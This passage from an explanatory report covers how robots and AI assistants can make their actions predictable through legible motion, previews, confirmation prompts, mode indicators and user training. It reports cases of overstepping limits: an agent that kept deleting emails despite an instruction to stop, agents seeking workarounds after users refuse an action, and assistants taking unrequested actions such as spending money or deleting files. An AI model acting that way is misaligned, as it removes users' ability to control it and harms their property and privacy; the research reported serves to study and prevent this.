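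### Robots that signal their next move

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 people each watched ten short videos of a four-legged robot and chose its next action from six options. Without any signal from the robot, they were right 14% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Body movements such as leaning raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written text to 88%. The text and speech stated the answer, for example "TURNING LEFT", so their figures mostly show whether people noticed the message and believed it. The videos also enlarged the robot's display, which would be harder to read on a real street.

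People's trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the signals, so a study that measured only trust would have missed this large improvement in prediction. Confidence did not match accuracy either. People who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, although their predictions were nearly always wrong. Those who saw body movements were right three times as often but rated their confidence lower, at 4.2.

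A robot can also show its goal through the path it takes. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable motion, which an observer expects when they already know the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal early. If two cups stand close together, a straight reach for the right-hand one is predictable, but an observer can't tell at first which cup the robot is reaching for. Swinging out to the right is less expected but makes the goal clear sooner.

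Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement. In simplified form, if both goals seem equally likely at the start,

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost),

where the extra cost is how much the movement so far has lengthened the best route to that goal. Suppose a straight reach has added nothing to the route to the right-hand cup and 0.3 units to the route to the left-hand one. The observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 57%. If the hand swings out instead, adding 0.5 units to the right-hand route and 2 to the left-hand one, the probability rises to 82%. The planner looks for a path that makes the true goal likely as early as possible.

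Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test this with videos of a dot, a robot called HERB and a human arm. Some rated how well each movement matched their expectations. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and scored higher the sooner they were right. Their scores averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

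In a second experiment, exaggerating the movement helped only up to a point. In a follow-up, the most exaggerated path made people less confident about the goal and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

The method also requires knowing what people expect. Viewers did not find HERB's straight reach more predictable than its curved one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers.

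Newer work extends the idea to learned controllers. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that lets designers adjust how strongly a robot's movement reveals its goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people who shared control with a robot whose movement made its goal clear used 27% less effort, apparently because they could see sooner that it had interpreted their intent correctly, but the task took 12% longer.

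### When the preview is wrong or late

A preview is useful only if the device then does what the preview showed. In the earlier example of the kitchen with two lights, random sampling makes the assistant choose the counter light instead of the ceiling light about once in 21 commands. If the assistant samples once for the preview and again for the action, the two will differ about 9% of the time (2 × 1/21 × 20/21). The user would be surprised more often than if they had seen no preview and expected the ceiling light.

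A designer can make the preview match the action by generating the instruction once, showing it to the user and then running that stored instruction. This should work for a lamp, because little changes in the second or two between preview and action. It works less well for a car or mobile robot, because it has to keep revising its plan as the scene changes.

Some robot models generate a video of the predicted result together with their next movements. *GreenWAM* (2026) compares such videos with the actual results on 50 simulated tasks. In one failure in a familiar setting, the video correctly showed the blocks ending up in the wrong order, so someone watching it could have stopped the robot. In another failure, with an unfamiliar background and lighting, the video did not match what happened. These are only two examples, but they suggest that previews may be least accurate in unfamiliar situations,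 where people most need them.

*Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested whether predicted videos help observers spot mistakes a robot is about to make. It found no measurable benefit, but the observers were two AI models instead of the people originally planned, and their judgements were too unreliable to show whether the videos help.

Previews are easier to use when the robot can wait. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes showing an operator the robot's next movement as a transparent figure, which can turn red if the robot can't reach the position. The operator can inspect the plan before running it.

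A driver has much less time. In the earlier red-light example, a driver who took two seconds to react stopped about 30 centimetres inside the lane of crossing traffic. If the car announced the move one second beforehand and the driver reacted two seconds after the announcement, the car would stop more than three and a half metres short of the lane. But the car can give that warning only if its controller selects the move at least a second before the car starts moving.

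### Asking for confirmation

With a confirmation, the user checks the device's plan instead of predicting it. A user who meant the front door and is asked "Unlock the back door?" also learns how the assistant understood the request.

When a device asks for approval, the question must describe the effect of the action, not just the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A home assistant should therefore ask whether to raise the bedroom from 21°C to 26°C, not whether to run a thermostat command.

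People may also approve out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But if an assistant is right 99 times out of 100, users can predict it well by assuming it is always right, and those who approve commands on that assumption will approve the wrong one too.

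*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain scans in which people responded less to a security warning each time they saw it. Their response recovered after a break, and declined less if the warning's appearance kept changing. This is a reason for devices to ask for confirmation only before a few serious actions, such as unlocking a door.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested confirmations on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions an AI model had flagged. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as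 spending money, and then saw prompts for the categories marked "ask". The table shows how often people approved the unrequested actions when asked.

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked about flagged actions | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
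| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never", but this doesn't explain the whole difference. When their automatic refusals are included, 60% of the unrequested actions still went ahead in the third group, compared with 40% in the first.

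Fatigue from too many prompts doesn't explain it either, since the third group saw about 11 prompts and the first saw 18. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so their sense of control was a poor indicator of how much they let through.

Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Yan also recruited extra people for only the third group after the initial random assignment. The tasks did not involve household devices, although the same problem could easily arise with a heating system or a lock.

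Yan also describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting emails anyway and ignored an instruction to stop. Designers therefore need ordinary software to hold the command until the user answers, instead of relying on the model to ask. They also need to consider what the agent does after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents often look for another way to do what the user has just refused.

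Having users check a whole plan has mixed results. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that people could correct an AI assistant's faulty plans but sometimes made good ones worse. Taking part did not reliably make their trust match how well the assistant performed.

### Showing the mode or version

An indicator shows the user which of several expectations applies. Rushby's light for altitude capture mode could do this because the mode had a name and a known effect. It is harder to display how an earlier conversation will affect a language model.

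*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a display for this kind of hidden state. The display showed the strength of six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, measured from patterns inside a small language model. It could update after every message.

The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations, the first without a display. In the second, 81 again had no display, 85 saw a single reading from the start of the conversation, and 80 saw a display that kept updating. Before each conversation, participants read the chatbot's instructions and predicted its traits, and afterwards they rated how it had behaved.

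Both displays made people's ratings more accurate. The average gain after the conversation was a modest 0.36 standard deviations, and the updating display did better than the fixed one by 0.32. Participants without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, but their ratings were no more accurate.

However, the researchers judged participants' accuracy against the model's internal scores, not its behavior. One participant ignored the display and rated the chatbot as extremely empathetic because its replies were kind. The researchers counted this as a large error because the internal empathy score was negative throughout, but the participant may have been right if the aim is to predict the next reply. The display also gave people much of the information they needed to match the scores.

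For a home assistant, a more useful indicator might list the facts that will affect the next command, such as "night setting on" or "'it' means the bedroom fan". Users could check these against what the device did. A long explanation may be less helpful. Karny and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in an AI system even when the explanations didn't reflect how it had reached its answer.

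A version label is even less informative, because it doesn't show users which old habits will stop working. Release notes could explain the changes, but 59% of people in Shen and colleagues' survey rarely or never read them. An assistant could instead mention a change the first time someone uses an affected command.

### Teaching people beforehand

Training gives people a mental model before they need it. In the Netherlands, drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they first activate Tesla's FSD, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). The car gives visual, audible and physical alerts if a driver stops paying attention. If the driver doesn't respond, FSD turns itself off and, as a last resort, brings the car to a controlled stop.

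A quiz can test whether drivers know these rules, because Tesla can write them down, but it can't teach drivers which intersections the car will misjudge. Drivers also take the quiz before their first use, and Tesla keeps changing the software afterward.

Drivers may also forget a lesson they rarely use, as Bill forgot his partial feedback theory of the thermostat. They might remember more than Bill did, since he had taken no formal course, but automation still surprises airline pilots even though they train regularly.

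Practice may teach more than a quiz, but it has limits too. Dragan and Srinivasa report that a robot's movements became easier to predict once people had got used to them, but that this practice had "severe limitations", especially when the movements were less natural. They suggest that robots should also learn from people how to move in the ways they expect.

People would need to practise again after each major software update. A tool like AutoPreview could let drivers do this on their usual roads before they install the new version. But Shen and colleagues warn that its messages could distract people while driving by hand, and might increase the risk of an accident.
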